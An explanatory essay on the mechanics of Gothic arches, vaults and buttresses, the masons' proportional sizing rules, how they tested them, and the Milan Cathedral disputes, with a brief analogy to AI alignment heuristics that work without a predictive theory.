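# Gothic masonry proportion rules, the theory that later explained them, and what the case suggests for AI alignment

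## What holds a stone vault up, and what can bring it down?

Gothic architecture is the style of pointed arches, ribbed stone ceilings (vaults) and large windows that spread from northern France in the mid-twelfth century and lasted into the sixteenth. Its tallest churches have vaults more than 40 metres above the floor. The masons who built them had no science of statics, the mechanics of forces in balance, and could not calculate the load on a pier or a wall. They relied on proportional rules, which made each wall and support a fixed fraction of the width the vault crossed, whatever the size of the church. Many of these buildings have now stood for seven or eight centuries. The theory that explains why they stand dates only from 1966, when the Cambridge engineer Jacques Heyman published the paper "The Stone Skeleton". Both the rules and the theory rest on elementary mechanics, which begins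 with the arch.

### How an arch stands

A mason builds an arch from wedge-shaped stones called voussoirs. Each is a little wider at the top than at the bottom, so it cannot drop through the ring without forcing its neighbours apart, and they press back on it. The arch's span (written s) is the clear horizontal distance it crosses, and its springing is the level at which it begins to rise from its supports. Heyman's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* explains that the ring cannot stand until the last stone, the keystone, is in place, so the mason lays the stones over a timber frame. Removing the frame is called decentering. The arch then carries its own weight for the first time and immediately starts to push its supports apart. The inclined force it exerts on them is called its thrust.

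No arch is free of this push. Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, gives the reason by cutting the arch in two at the crown. Half an arch, left alone, topples inward. It stands only because the other half, which would topple the opposite way, leans against it, and Huerta recalls Leonardo da Vinci's description of an arch as a strength made of two weaknesses. The size of the push follows from the balance of turning effects about the springing. Let W be the weight of the half-arch, a the horizontal distance from the springing to its centre of gravity, and h the height of the crown above the springing. The weight turns the half-arch inward with a moment of W × a. The horizontal push H from the other half turns it back with a moment of H × h. The two balance when

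H = W × a / h.

W and a are never zero, so H is never zero. A flatter arch also pushes harder than a steeper one. If each half weighs 10 tonnes and its centre of gravity lies 2 metres in from the springing, an arch with a rise of 5 metres pushes outward with a force of 4 tonnes. Halving the rise to 2.5 metres doubles the force to 8 tonnes.

Joints lower in the ring carry the weight of more stones, so the vertical part of the force grows from the crown to the springing. The horizontal part stays the same because gravity acts only downward. The arch therefore pushes down and outward on its support for as long as it stands.

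Supports always yield slightly to this force, which widens the span a little. The arch accommodates the wider span by cracking open at three joints, usually one near the crown and one towards each side. Heyman stresses that an arch in this state is perfectly stable. Such cracks are normal in old masonry.

### From the arch to the rib vault

The simplest vault is the barrel vault, an arch extended lengthwise into a tunnel. It pushes outward along the whole length of both walls, so they must be thick everywhere and can have few openings. Roman builders avoided this by crossing two barrel vaults at right angles. A crossed vault brings its weight down to the four corners of the bay, the rectangle of floor that it covers. *Design and Analysis of Cross Vaults Along History*, by Gaetani, Monti and colleagues, cites the Basilica of Maxentius and the Baths of Diocletian, where such vaults span more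 than 25 metres.

Gothic masons kept the crossed form and marked its lines with ribs, slender stone arches visible from below. Diagonal ribs run from corner to corner of the bay, transverse ribs cross the church from side to side, and wall ribs follow the side walls. Thin curved panels of masonry, called webs, fill the spaces between the ribs. These rib vaults could be very light, which reduced their thrust. Gaetani and colleagues report spans of 10 to 15 metres with a thickness of only 20 centimetres. Because the load arrived at the corners, the wall between them no longer had to carry the vault, and the builders could fill it with glass.

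The pointed arch made the geometry easier because the mason could choose its height separately from its span. A semicircular arch is always half as high as it is wide, so arches of different spans rise to different heights and meet awkwardly over any bay that is not square. Pointed arches also tend to be steeper, and by the formula above a steeper arch pushes less.

Scholars long disagreed about what the ribs do. According to Valcárcel, Domínguez and colleagues (2003), in *Structural Behaviour Of Gothic Vaults*, some followed the nineteenth-century French architect Viollet-le-Duc, who thought the ribs uniquely effective, while others followed the later critic Pol Abraham, who thought them useless. Gaetani and colleagues, drawing on Heyman, are closer to Abraham. They argue that forces concentrate where two webs meet, but that the vault could balance without ribs there. The dispute matters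 little for the supports, because the load comes down at the same corners with or without ribs.

The supports must now resist the outward push of a whole bay at a few points high above the ground.

### A Gothic choir in cross-section

The choir is the eastern arm of a large church, around and in front of the high altar. In cross-section, it has a tall central space with a lower aisle on each side. Two rows of piers, joined by arches, separate the central space from the aisles. Above these arches there is often a shallow arcaded passage, the triforium, and above that is the clerestory, the tier of high windows. The high vault springs from the walls at clerestory level. A steep timber roof above the vault keeps rain off the stone, and the vault gives the church some protection if the roof burns.

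A buttress is a mass of masonry that resists thrust. The aisles kept masons from setting buttresses directly against the wall under the high vault, so the main buttress stands outside the aisles and a flying buttress connects it to the wall over the aisle roof. *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings* (Heyman, 2018) treats the flying buttress as an inclined arch that carries the vault's thrust to the main buttress. Because its upper edge is usually straight, a straight line of force fits inside it from end to end, and only the crushing of its stone would limit the thrust it could carry. The flying buttress also needs a minimum thrust from the vault. Because it is an arch, it pushes against the church wall, and the vault must push back at least as hard for it to stand.

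Westminster Abbey shows how the arrangement varies with the site. On its north side, two flying buttresses stand one above the other. The lower one props the vault, and the upper one takes the wind load on the timber roof and helps stop it from spreading. On the south side, a cloister adjoins the aisle, so the main buttress stands further out. The two upper flying buttresses reach it in two spans, with a fairly slender pier in between. A third level, over the cloister, props the vault of the aisle.

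The vault's thrust tends to tip the outer buttress over its outer foot, and the buttress's weight holds it down. Masons often added a heavy stone pinnacle, which turns the combined force towards the vertical and so keeps it further inside the masonry. The cathedral of Palma de Mallorca takes this use of weight to an extreme. Its nave is 20 metres wide and 42 metres high, and its columns look far too thin to resist the sideways push of the aisle vaults. Huerta found that they hold because the unknown master piled pyramids of stone and heavy cross-walls on top of the high vaults. Their weight comes down through the columns, and the push of the aisle vaults barely deflects it. The added weight also increased the thrust of the high vault itself, and the outer buttresses that receive this thrust are 8 metres deep, which Huerta calls the biggest in Gothic architecture.

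### Crushing, sliding and turning

Masonry is a pile of blocks. Its joints withstand compression very well, but they pull apart easily because mortar is weak. The pile can fail if the stone crushes, if one block slides over another, or if the blocks turn about their edges and the joints open.

A modern engineer would first check whether the stone might crush, but in a Gothic church that danger is remote. Nineteenth-century engineers expressed the strength of a stone as the height at which a column of it would crush its own base. Heyman gives 2 kilometres for a medium sandstone and 10 for granite. Huerta's more cautious figures for sandstone work out at about 1 kilometre. The vault at Beauvais, the tallest of any Gothic cathedral, is only 48 metres high. Its piers carry more than their own weight, but Huerta puts the mean stress in the main pillars at 1.3 newtons per square millimetre, and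 a medium sandstone crushes at about 20. In Heyman's round figures, the piers under a cathedral's tower are stressed to less than a tenth of the stone's strength, and flying buttresses and the webs of vaults to about a hundredth.

These figures are averages. When a joint opens, the whole force passes through a narrow strip at its edge, where the stress can be very high. *The Stone Skeleton* (Boothby and Coronelli, 2024), a critical commentary with the same main title as Heyman's paper, includes photographs of a small column at Milan Cathedral and a flying buttress at Reims. Boothby and Coronelli think the compression damage there may be a sign of danger to the whole structure. Heyman had treated such local splintering as harmless.

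Friction usually prevents stones from sliding. Huerta takes the coefficient of friction between stones as about 0.5, so the force across a joint can slant by about 27 degrees from the perpendicular before one stone slips on the other. It seldom slants that far in a well-cut arch, where the joints are roughly square to the force. But Boothby and Coronelli show displaced stones in the arches and ribs of Milan, often where a support had given way, and they argue that sliding is too common in real collapses to rule out by assumption. A flat arch can fail only by sliding, because its geometry prevents it from folding. *Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures* also mentions slipping at the head of a flying buttress. The usual assumption that masonry does not slide is therefore a good approximation for most arches, but not for some of the most important parts of a cathedral.

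An arch typically fails when its stones turn at the joints. As long as the compressive force passes well inside a joint, the two stones press together over a broad surface. If the force moves to the edge, the joint opens on the far side and the stones pivot about the edge where they still touch. Engineers call this a hinge. An arch with three hinges still stands, as the cracked arches above show. If a fourth forms, and the hinges alternate between the lower and upper faces of the ring, the arch becomes a mechanism, a linkage of rigid pieces that can fold and fall without any stone breaking.

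A buttress can also turn about its outer foot, and arches often fall because their buttresses move. In *Collapse of Masonry Structures*, Ochsendorf (2002) studied arches on supports that lean outward as their foundations shift. The lean widens the span, which flattens the arch and raises its thrust. It also moves the buttress's weight closer to its outer edge, so the buttress can resist less thrust. As the buttress begins to overturn, its masonry cracks and it loses much more of its resistance. Ochsendorf nevertheless found that in most cases the arch falls and the buttresses stay standing.

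A vault that survives decentering has passed a severe test, but its shape can go on changing for centuries. Boothby and Coronelli describe vaults at Beverley Minster, in northern England, that sag by more than 10 centimetres in places, apparently because the buttresses have rotated and the masonry has slowly deformed under constant load, which engineers call creep.

### Strength and stability

Crushing is a failure of strength, the material's resistance to breaking. Stability is the structure's resistance to overturning or folding at its joints. Sliding depends on friction, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Engineers trained on steel and concrete tend to think about strength first, which can badly mislead them about masonry.

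Huerta gives the example of a semicircular stone arch with a span of 18 metres. Its ring must be about 1 metre thick to stand; a thinner ring folds under its own weight. An engineer who started from this ring and added only enough stone to keep the stress within a fifth of sandstone's crushing strength would add 80 millimetres. The arch would pass the strength calculation but still be on the verge of collapse. A builder who cared about stability would make the ring two or three times the minimum thickness, and the stress would then hardly be worth calculating.

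In a larger copy of a building every stress is higher, because weight grows faster than the area that carries it. But whether an arch folds depends on its shape, which stays the same in a larger copy. If stability is what matters, a rule that sets a thickness as a fraction of the span could therefore be right at every scale.

### From practice to theory

The masons did not know this argument. Gothic building began around 1140, and according to Gaetani and colleagues, masons handed down their rules mostly in secret for most of the period that followed. In 1284 part of the choir of Beauvais collapsed, for reasons that are still in dispute. The surviving German texts that give sizes for vaults and their supports come from the end of the tradition. An anonymous treatise on the measurements of the choir dates from about 1500, and the instructions of the master mason Lorenz Lechler date from 1516.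 In a 1966 paper, Heyman showed that a theory engineers had devised for steel frames also applied to stone. By then, iron, steel and concrete had long since displaced masonry in large structures.

This sequence is relevant to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of that work consists of alignment heuristics, which are training or testing practices that developers keep because they have worked on the models built so far, without a theory to predict when they will fail. Each new generation of models is in some respects larger or more capable than the ones those practices worked on, much as a new cathedral could be taller than any its master had seen. If the masons made their vaults reliable before anyone could explain them, whether AI developers can do the same depends on how much of the masons' success came from their methods and how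 much from the particular properties of stone.

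## What rules did the masons use?

A mason following the surviving German texts began with the clear span of the choir and derived almost every other size in the church from it. *Vom des Chores Mass* ("On the Measure of the Choir"), an anonymous treatise of about 1500, states this principle most plainly. It calls the choir "the fundament and the origin of all the rules", in the English version that Huerta prints, and derives the wall thickness and the templates for the carved stones from the choir's span.

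### Sizes from the span of the choir

The two main fractions are

wall thickness = s/10

buttress depth = 3 × wall thickness = 3s/10.

The depth of a buttress is the distance it runs outward from the church, in the direction of the thrust. A choir 10 metres wide therefore has walls 1 metre thick and buttresses 3 metres deep. For a choir 20 metres wide, the mason applies the same fractions and gets 2 metres and 6 metres. Gaetani and colleagues point out that the German fractions give the depth at the foot of the buttress, so the mason could taper it towards the top.

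Only three German works of the period are known to give sizes for vaults and their supports: *Vom des Chores Mass*; the *Wiener Werkmeisterbuch*, a fifteenth-century handbook by an unknown writer; and the Instructions (*Unterweisungen*) that Lorenz Lechler, architect to the court at Heidelberg, wrote for his son Moritz in 1516. Lechler mostly gives short numerical rules. He makes the side aisles half as wide as the central space, and the walls and piers a tenth of its span. The capitals sit either one span or one and a half spans above the floor. Ungewitter's *Lehrbuch der gotischen Konstruktionen*, a German handbook of 1890, reports that Lechler called one and a half widths the "right height" for the crown of the vault but also allowed two or three. A choir 10 metres wide could thus be 15, 20 or 30 metres high. The fractions for the wall and the buttress stay the same whatever the height,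 although the German builders adjusted slightly for the kind of stone.

Masons also sized the ribs from the span, s. Gaetani and colleagues list the transverse arch of the nave at s/22.5, and the diagonal rib at s/30 high and s/60 wide. In a nave 10 metres wide, the transverse arch is 44 centimetres thick and the diagonal rib is 33 centimetres high and 17 wide. The wall is s/10 thick, so the diagonal rib's height is a third of the wall's thickness and its width is a sixth. Masons used the wall thickness as a second, smaller module to size the ribs and the mullions, the upright stone bars that divide a window.

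He could do this without arithmetic, by drawing squares inside squares. Each new square has its corners at the midpoints of the previous square's sides, so its sides are 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as long. Two steps halve the side. For a wall 1 metre thick, the successive squares have sides of 71, 50, 35 and 25 centimetres. Lechler asks for mullion templates in two sizes, which he calls "old" and "young", in the ratio 7 to 5. Tanigawa (1993) traces these sizes to three such squares with sides in the ratio 10 : 7 : 5, where 7 is a convenient rounding of 7.07.

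The same construction may explain an odd figure elsewhere in the German rules. Gaetani and colleagues give the nave buttress a depth of s/4.14, compared with s/3.33 for the choir. A wall of s/10 has a square cross-section whose diagonal is √2 × s/10. Adding the wall and the diagonal gives 0.241s, or s/4.14, which is 2.41 metres for a 10-metre nave. If this reading is right, the mason found the depth with compasses, and modern editors converted it to a decimal.

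### Derand's construction

A different rule starts from the shape of the arch. The French Jesuit François Derand printed it in his 1643 book on vaults, but it became better known as Blondel's rule, after the architect François Blondel, who repeated it in 1675. The rule is older than either book. Gaetani and colleagues, citing the historian Werner Müller, report that it appeared in a 1546 treatise by Boccojani, now lost, and Derand himself thought it was Gothic.

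The mason draws the inner curve of the transverse arch and divides it into three equal lengths. He draws a straight line from one of the two division points to the nearer springing, and extends it beyond the springing by its own length. The end of the line marks the outer face of the buttress. Because the two halves of the line have the same length and slope, the depth of the buttress equals the horizontal distance from the division point to the springing. Elementary geometry gives this distance for any arch.

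A semicircular arch has a radius of s/2, and each third of it covers 60 degrees. The division point lies (s/2) × cos 60° = s/4 from the centre line, while the springing lies s/2 from it. The difference is

s/2 − s/4 = s/4.

In an equilateral pointed arch, the mason strikes each side from the opposite springing with a radius equal to the whole span. Each side covers 60 degrees, so the two together cover 120 and each third covers 40. The depth is

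s − s × cos 40° = 0.234s.

A segmental arch is a shallow piece of a circle. If it covers 120 degrees, its radius is s/√3, or 0.577s. Its springings lie 60 degrees either side of the vertical and its division points 20 degrees, which gives

0.577s × (sin 60° − sin 20°) = 0.303s.

At a span of 10 metres, the buttress is 2.34 metres deep for the pointed arch, 2.50 for the semicircle and 3.03 for the segmental arch. The construction correctly gives deeper buttresses to flatter arches, which push harder. For thin arches of the same span and thickness, a balance of moments gives the semicircle about 1.4 times the thrust of the equilateral pointed arch, and the segmental arch about 2.2 times. Derand's buttresses for these two arches are only 7 and 29 per cent deeper than the one for the pointed arch. A deeper buttress is both heavier and harder to tip, so its resistance grows faster than its depth,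 but nothing in the construction matches that resistance to the thrust.

The construction also ignores the thickness of the arch and the height of the buttress. *Masonry cross vaults*, by Gaetani, Monti and colleagues, recounts that the Roman architect Giuseppe Valadier raised both objections in 1832. Two arches with the same inner curve receive the same buttress even if one carries a web 20 centimetres thick and the other a heavy masonry vault whose thrust is several times greater. They also receive the same buttress whether they spring 5 or 25 metres above the ground. A higher springing gives the thrust more leverage to tip the buttress, but the taller buttress also weighs more, so ignoring height does less harm than it first appears to. Valadier proposed his own graphical method but offered no proof of it.

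The Spanish architect Hernán Ruiz the Younger had dealt with part of this problem in 1560. He included the thickness of the arch in a similar construction, which Gaetani and colleagues think may be the first rule to allow for the weight of the vault. Ruiz required the arch to be at least s/10 thick and told builders to pack masonry infill behind it up to half its height. His rule gives a buttress of about 0.30s, while Derand's gives about 0.25s. They differ partly because Ruiz, like the Germans, measured the buttress at its foot, while Derand's construction fixes it at the springing, so a buttress that tapers as it rises could satisfy both.

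Huerta tested Derand's construction on the cathedral of Gerona in Catalonia and the much smaller Sainte-Chapelle in Paris, and found that it fits the buttresses of both. Both are fair tests of the construction as drawn, because their buttresses stand directly against the wall of a single wide space. But Huerta picked these two buildings to illustrate the rule, so they are weak evidence that masons in general used it.

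### Rodrigo Gil's square roots

All these rules are proportional, but Rodrigo Gil de Hontañón, one of the leading architects of sixteenth-century Spain, devised some that are not. He wrote them in a booklet between about 1544 and 1554. The original is lost, and the rules survive because Simón García copied parts of it in 1681.

Gil's formula for the buttress of a rib vault is

depth = ⅔ × √(h + ⅔R),

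where h is the height of the buttress up to the springing, and R is the combined length of the ribs that meet there, each measured from the springing to its keystone. He leaves out the ribs along the wall. The depth includes the thickness of the wall, and the breadth of the buttress is half its depth. For the piers inside the church he gives

diameter = ½ × √(h + w + s),

where w is the length of the bay along the nave. All the measurements are in Castilian feet of about 0.28 metres. The unit matters here in a way that it does not for a proportional rule. A tenth of the span is a tenth in any measure, but the square root of a length changes with the foot in which the mason expresses it. A builder who used Gil's formula with the foot of another country would obtain a different buttress for the same church.

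The effect of size shows up in a plain vault over a square bay, with semicircular transverse and diagonal ribs and a springing twice as high as the span. Half the transverse arch measures 0.79s, and each of the two half-diagonals measures 1.11s, so R is very close to 3s. The quantity under the root is then 2s + 2s = 4s, and the formula shrinks to

depth = 4/3 × √s.

A span of 36 feet (10.1 metres) requires a buttress 8 feet (2.2 metres) deep, which is 22 per cent of the span. A span of 81 feet (22.7 metres) requires one 12 feet (3.4 metres) deep, which is 15 per cent of the span. The second span is 2.25 times as long as the first, but its buttress is only 1.5 times as deep. The table compares these results with the proportional rules.

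| Rule | Depth at a span of 10.1 m | Depth at a span of 22.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| German choir, 3s/10, at the foot | 3.0 m | 6.8 m |
| Derand, semicircular arch, s/4, at the springing | 2.5 m | 5.7 m |
| Gil, plain vault as above, at the springing | 2.2 m | 3.4 m |

The German and Spanish rules give similar buttress depths for the narrower church, but for the wider one the German buttress is twice as deep as the Spanish one.

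Gaetani and colleagues made a similar comparison using the more elaborate ribs of Salamanca Cathedral, whose nave is 13 metres wide. Gil's formula agreed with a depth of s/4 only for spans between 9 and 13 metres. It gave deeper buttresses below that range and shallower ones above it. They cite Huerta, who attributes this trend to the stabilising effect of weight, which increases with the size of the building. They add that Gil may have meant the formula for a limited range of spans, in which case we can infer little about his beliefs from its result at 22 metres. The second reason seems at least as likely, because Gil also recommended a buttress depth of s/4 in the same booklet, without explanation, and the two rules conflict badly for a very large church but hardly at all for one of ordinary size.

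The origin of the formulas is unclear. Sanabria (1982), in *The Mechanization of Design in the 16th Century*, discusses seven of Gil's formulas for buttresses and concludes that he did not derive them from the medieval science of weights, the study of levers and balances. Sanabria thinks they came from fresh experiment, traditional Gothic geometry and new arithmetical procedures. *The medieval 'scientia' of structures*, an earlier paper by Huerta, also treats them as empirical. Huerta sees Gil's departures from proportion as finer adjustments to particular problems, such as the buttressing of thin domed vaults, the weight of keystones and the walls of towers. Gaetani and colleagues call the formula for piers clearly incorrect, though they credit Gil with seeing that a pier must be thicker if it is taller or carries a larger area of vault.

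Other parts of the booklet have no visible connection with loads. Gil sized the ribs by comparing them to the fingers of a hand: s/20 for the transverse arch, s/24 for the diagonals, s/28 for the intermediate ribs and s/30 for those along the wall. When s is 10 metres, these come to 50, 42, 36 and 33 centimetres, which are reasonable sizes and a little heavier than the German ribs. Not every rule in the manuals deserved trust. In the following century, the Spanish friar Lorenzo de San Nicolás wrote that a rounded cross vault needed no buttresses if the builder filled in behind its lowest third.

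### Rules that fix a form

Many instructions in the late Gothic booklets have nothing to do with whether a building will stand. The best known are in Matthäus Roriczer's 1486 booklet on the correct design of pinnacles. Roriczer starts with a square for the plan of the pinnacle's base, inscribes a turned square inside it, then another inside that, and uses the resulting lines to fix the shaft and its mouldings. He then draws the elevation by stacking up lengths taken from the plan, a step German writers call *Auszug*, or "pulling out". A mason who follows Roriczer will produce a well-formed pinnacle of any size, but the procedure doesn't include the span or thrust of a vault, so he won't learn how heavy the pinnacle must be to steady the buttress beneath it.

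A structural rule, by contrast, ties the size of a support to the arch that pushes on it. Derand's construction and Gil's buttress formula clearly do this, but the German fractions are harder to classify. Huerta counts them as structural rules, while Gaetani and colleagues describe the German list as a set of geometrical proportions without any structural purpose. The texts do not settle the matter because their writers give sizes without reasons. The masons may not have made this distinction, and may have considered s/10 both the handsome and the safe thickness for a wall.

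A structurally sensible proportion doesn't prove that its author chose it for structural reasons. In 1567 the Italian architect Pietro Cataneo published the dimensions of five churches that he had planned to resemble the body of Christ. The depth of his buttresses is a third of the clear span of the aisle, close to what Ruiz obtained from the thickness of his arches. Either Cataneo adjusted his symbolism to suit what builders already did, or a wide range of depths is safe and almost any traditional figure falls within it.

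### How closely the buildings follow the rules

Historians have argued for more than a century about how much geometry they can infer from a Gothic building. Many drew networks of triangles, squares and circles over published plans and claimed to have found the master's design. The art historian Paul Frankl reviewed this literature in 1960 and doubted that anyone could prove schemes with hundreds of lines. With that many lines, some will pass through important features by chance. Around 1970 Konrad Hecht checked the geometrical theories about the tower of Freiburg Minster against a recent survey and showed that most did not fit. He concluded that Gothic builders had worked with whole-number multiples of a basic unit, and not with geometry at all.

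Hecht was right to criticise careless geometry, but his alternative, a table of whole numbers, can describe almost any building. He also gave no reason why a master should have picked those numbers, which may be rounded geometrical lengths. Lechler, for example, states the ratio for his mullions as 7 to 5, but the squares in his manuscripts show that it stands for √2. The two values differ by 1 per cent, or about 10 centimetres over 10 metres. A laser survey can easily detect that difference, but a medieval crew setting out foundations with ropes and rods might have made an error just as large.

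Surviving design drawings are firmer evidence because they preserve compass pricks and the uninked lines that the draughtsman scored before he drew. They leave little doubt that Gothic designers worked geometrically at the drawing board. But any particular scheme proposed for a finished building can still be challenged, and *Einige Überlegungen zu dem Verhältnis von Arithmetik und Geometrie* (Nußbaum, 2022) was still discussing how arithmetic and geometry were related in the design of Gothic masonry.

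The structural rules could be tested more simply. A surveyor could measure the span and buttress depth of a few hundred churches and see whether the ratios cluster near a quarter or three tenths. Gaetani and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no such statistical survey existed. Until someone carries one out, the claim that masons followed these fractions rests on a handful of texts and individual buildings that happen to match them.

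The texts are also late. Roriczer's booklet appeared two centuries after the choir of Beauvais fell, and Derand's book more than three and a half centuries after. They come mainly from Germany and Spain, while Beauvais is in northern France. The best-known French document of the thirteenth century, the portfolio of Villard de Honnecourt, contains many drawings with scattered comments but never explains at length how a master designed a church. The rules of Villard's time may have differed from those later written down.

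The type of building differs too. Lechler describes a hall church, in which the aisles rise to about the same height as the central space and help support it. The German choir rule and Derand's construction suit a buttress that stands directly against the wall it supports. None of these rules gives the size of a flying buttress, or of the outer pier that receives its thrust across an aisle. The master of Beauvais had to size both for the highest vault yet attempted. He very probably used fractions of some kind, since later masons in several countries did, but no surviving text records which ones.

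## How did masons learn the rules and check them?

The men who wrote down the rules gave sizes without explaining how anyone had arrived at them. No contemporary account describes how a crew built a Gothic vault, so *The Construction of Gothic Cathedrals* (Fitchen, 1981) reconstructs the process from manuscript illustrations and the buildings themselves. Any account of what masons learned on site is likewise partly inferred from how masonry behaves.

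### Watching a new vault

A master got his first real evidence at decentering. Until then the timber frame carried the stones, and a buttress of half the proper depth would have looked as sound as a good one. Once the carpenters eased the frame away, the vault pushed its supports apart and its crown sank, and he could measure how far. If an arch of span s and height h turns at its crown and its springings, and its supports move apart by a distance d, the crown drops by roughly

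d × s / 4h.

Suppose the supports of an arch spanning 10 metres move apart by 40 millimetres. The crown drops 20 millimetres if the arch is 5 metres high, and 40 millimetres if it is 2.5 metres high. Each wall has moved 20 millimetres, which is a lean of one in a thousand if the wall is 20 metres high. Nobody would notice a lean that small by eye, but a plumb line would show it.

A crown that dropped a little and then stopped was no cause for alarm, since an arch is still stable with three cracks. If it kept dropping, the buttresses were probably tilting, and the master might still have time to prop the wall and thicken the buttresses. Crews also seldom vaulted the many similar bays of a large church all at once, so each finished bay was a test for the next.

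Medieval lime mortar set very slowly, as Fitchen discusses in an appendix. While it was soft, the stones could settle into new positions without much damage. Any cracks showed where the joints were opening. Cracks on the underside of an arch at the crown and on its top surface further down meant that its supports had spread. A mason could fill the cracks with fresh mortar and check a month later whether they had reopened. He didn't need a theory of forces to do this, but he did need to know that some cracks are harmless.

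He also saw the church in many unfinished states. *Some Notes on Gothic Building Processes* (Huerta and Ruiz, 2006), a study of the expert opinions on Segovia Cathedral, points out that a cathedral has to be in equilibrium at every stage of the work. For example, a flying buttress pushes on the church wall before there is a vault to push back. Somebody had to decide the order of building and where to put the props, and a bad decision could show within days.

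Other faults take far longer to appear. Foundations settle over decades, masonry creeps, and the worst storm of a century may come long after the master has died. Masons could therefore learn a lot from decentering about buttresses that were much too small, but very little about ones that were slightly too small.

### Learning from other churches

Masters travelled, so they could learn from trouble at other sites. *First Principles* (Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield, 2016), a study of Milan Cathedral's early records, mentions a visit by Antonio di Vincenzo, the architect of the vast church of San Petronio in Bologna. He was at Milan from 17 to 27 March 1393 and then spent six days at the cathedral in Florence.

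Robert Mark and William Clark (1984) went much further in *Gothic Structural Experimentation*, arguing that Gothic builders used the cathedrals themselves as models, changed their designs as structural problems emerged, and quickly passed the news from site to site. They based this on the pattern of buttressing from church to church. Mark had also studied cathedrals with photoelastic models, pieces of clear plastic in which polarised light reveals the stress. But such a model is one continuous solid, unlike a church, which is built of blocks whose joints can open.

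Notre-Dame in Paris is an obvious test case because its buttressing certainly changed. According to *ALTIOR* (2023), a French research proposal, the original system disappeared during alterations of about 1300 and Viollet-le-Duc's nineteenth-century restoration. Clark and Mark believe the builders first used flying buttresses there when they reached the nave. If they are right, the builders put up a very tall choir without flying buttresses and then adopted them for the nave, which looks like learning from experience.

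Specialists disagree about what the original buttressing system was. *ALTIOR* lists reconstructions with plain buttresses, with flying buttresses stacked one above another, and with flying buttresses that crossed the aisles in either one span or two. Stephen Murray (1998) concluded that the twelfth-century cathedral probably already had long flying buttresses much like the present ones, in which case later builders had little to correct.

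Scholars used to place the Paris nave, and with it the first flying buttresses, in the 1180s, but *A revised chronology for Early Gothic* dates the carving of the nave's first six bays to the early 1190s. Work on the present cathedral of Chartres began after a fire in 1194. Its master could have copied the shape of the Paris flying buttresses, but he would have had almost no time to see how they aged.

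Builders could introduce a new form of buttress without responding to a structural fault. *The Openwork Flying Buttresses of Amiens Cathedral* (1997) argues that they introduced the first pierced flying buttresses because of special circumstances at each church. It is plausible that designs spread quickly, but much harder to show that they spread because someone had seen a crack.

### Small models

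A mason could also build a small model of an arch. He would cut blocks to the shape of the voussoirs, set them on a frame without mortar, and remove the frame. If the arch stood, he could slide its supports apart until it collapsed, or try thinner buttresses until one tipped over. The result would hold for the real arch because stability depends on shape, not size. Huerta, in *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*, thinks such models help explain the remarkable progress of masonry construction between Roman times and the late Renaissance.

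The evidence is better for the end of that period than for the great age of French cathedrals. Huerta traces the use of block models from 1400 and discusses Leonardo da Vinci, Robert Hooke and Christopher Wren, then a long series of French and British experimenters from 1717 onwards. A block model leaves out soft ground, slow-setting mortar and weak stone, so a design could pass the test and still fail on a bad foundation. The wooden models in the Milan records were used instead to show the deputies who ran the works what a proposed cathedral would look like.

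### The dispute over height at Milan

Work on Milan Cathedral, the largest Gothic church in Italy, began in 1386. The ground plan had a nave 32 braccia wide and two aisles on each side, each 16 braccia wide, measured between the centres of the piers. This made the total width 96 braccia, or about 57 metres. By 1391 the east end was rising, and the deputies urgently needed to decide how high to build the piers and vaults.

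They called in Gabriele Stornaloco, an expert in geometry from Piacenza. He drew an equilateral triangle across the full width of the church, which gave a height of

96 × √3/2 = 83.1 braccia.

He rounded this up to 84 and divided it into six units of 14, which he used to set the height of every vault. Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield doubt that the masters needed a mathematician for this, since they could draw the triangle to scale and measure it. They think his job was to give a geometer's approval to a scheme that a German master had probably already proposed.

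On 1 May 1392 the deputies put a list of questions to fourteen engineers, who kept the triangle but lowered the church.

| Height in braccia | Stornaloco, 1391 | Meeting of 1392 | As built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springing of the outer aisle vaults | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Springing of the inner aisle vaults | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Springing of the nave vault | 56 | 52 | 52 |
| Crown of the nave vault | 84 | 76 | about 78 |

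Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield, developing an idea of Giuseppe Valentini's, argue that the engineers kept Stornaloco's equilateral triangles but drew them on shorter bases. This is a simpler explanation than the one historians long believed, that the engineers had replaced his triangles with flatter ones. Stornaloco measured between the centres of the piers, but a mason setting up the frame for a vault works with the clear span between their faces, which was about 14 braccia in the aisles and 28 in the nave. Equilateral triangles on those bases are about 12 and 24 braccia high, compared with heights of 14 and 28 in Stornaloco's scheme, and the differences add up from one vault to the next.

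Thirteen engineers agreed to the new heights. The fourteenth, the German master Heinrich Parler, whose criticisms had led to the meeting, rejected all the answers. One of the deputies recalled in 1401 that Parler had argued for the correct triangle, which suggests that he wanted Stornaloco's original heights. Earlier scholars, including Paul Frankl and James Ackerman, had thought he wanted an even taller church designed on squares. The deputies dismissed Parler in July 1392 for damaging the building and directing the work badly. That September they also had the wooden model, probably of Stornaloco's scheme, put out of sight.

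### Jean Mignot and "ars sine scientia nihil est"

The deputies brought in the Parisian master Jean Mignot in 1399, after two of their own architects had died. He soon gave them a long written list of defects. The local engineers declined to answer 29 of his points, saying that these points added nothing of substance. Mignot tried again on 25 January 1400.

Mignot said that all the buttresses around the church were too weak and that each should be three times as thick as a pier inside the church. The engineers answered that one braccio of their marble and local stone was as strong as two of French stone. The Latin of the minutes is awkward, but the engineers seem to have said that their buttresses were one and a half times as thick as the piers. Counting each braccio as two makes that equal to the three Mignot wanted. They added that larger buttresses would have darkened the church.

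By modern standards, this reply should have addressed stability rather than strength. Mignot's position was not much better, since he gave a multiple of the pier's thickness without explaining why it would be safe.

He also said that the four towers meant to support the tiburio, the great lantern over the crossing, lacked adequate piers and foundations and would certainly fall. He complained that ignorant people claimed pointed vaults were stronger and less of a burden than round ones. Worse, they had told him that the *scientia* of geometry had no place in such matters, because *scientia* was one thing and *ars* another. Mignot replied "ars sine scientia nihil est" (*ars* without *scientia* is nothing).

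The engineers defended the towers by arguing that the masonry beneath them consisted of large stones with iron clamps, that their weight would bear straight down, and that what is upright cannot fall. They also compared the towers around the lantern to the four evangelists around the throne of God. They then cited Aristotle, rather loosely, to argue that a church of straight lines and compass curves already followed geometry, and reversed Mignot's phrase to say that *scientia* without *ars* is nothing.

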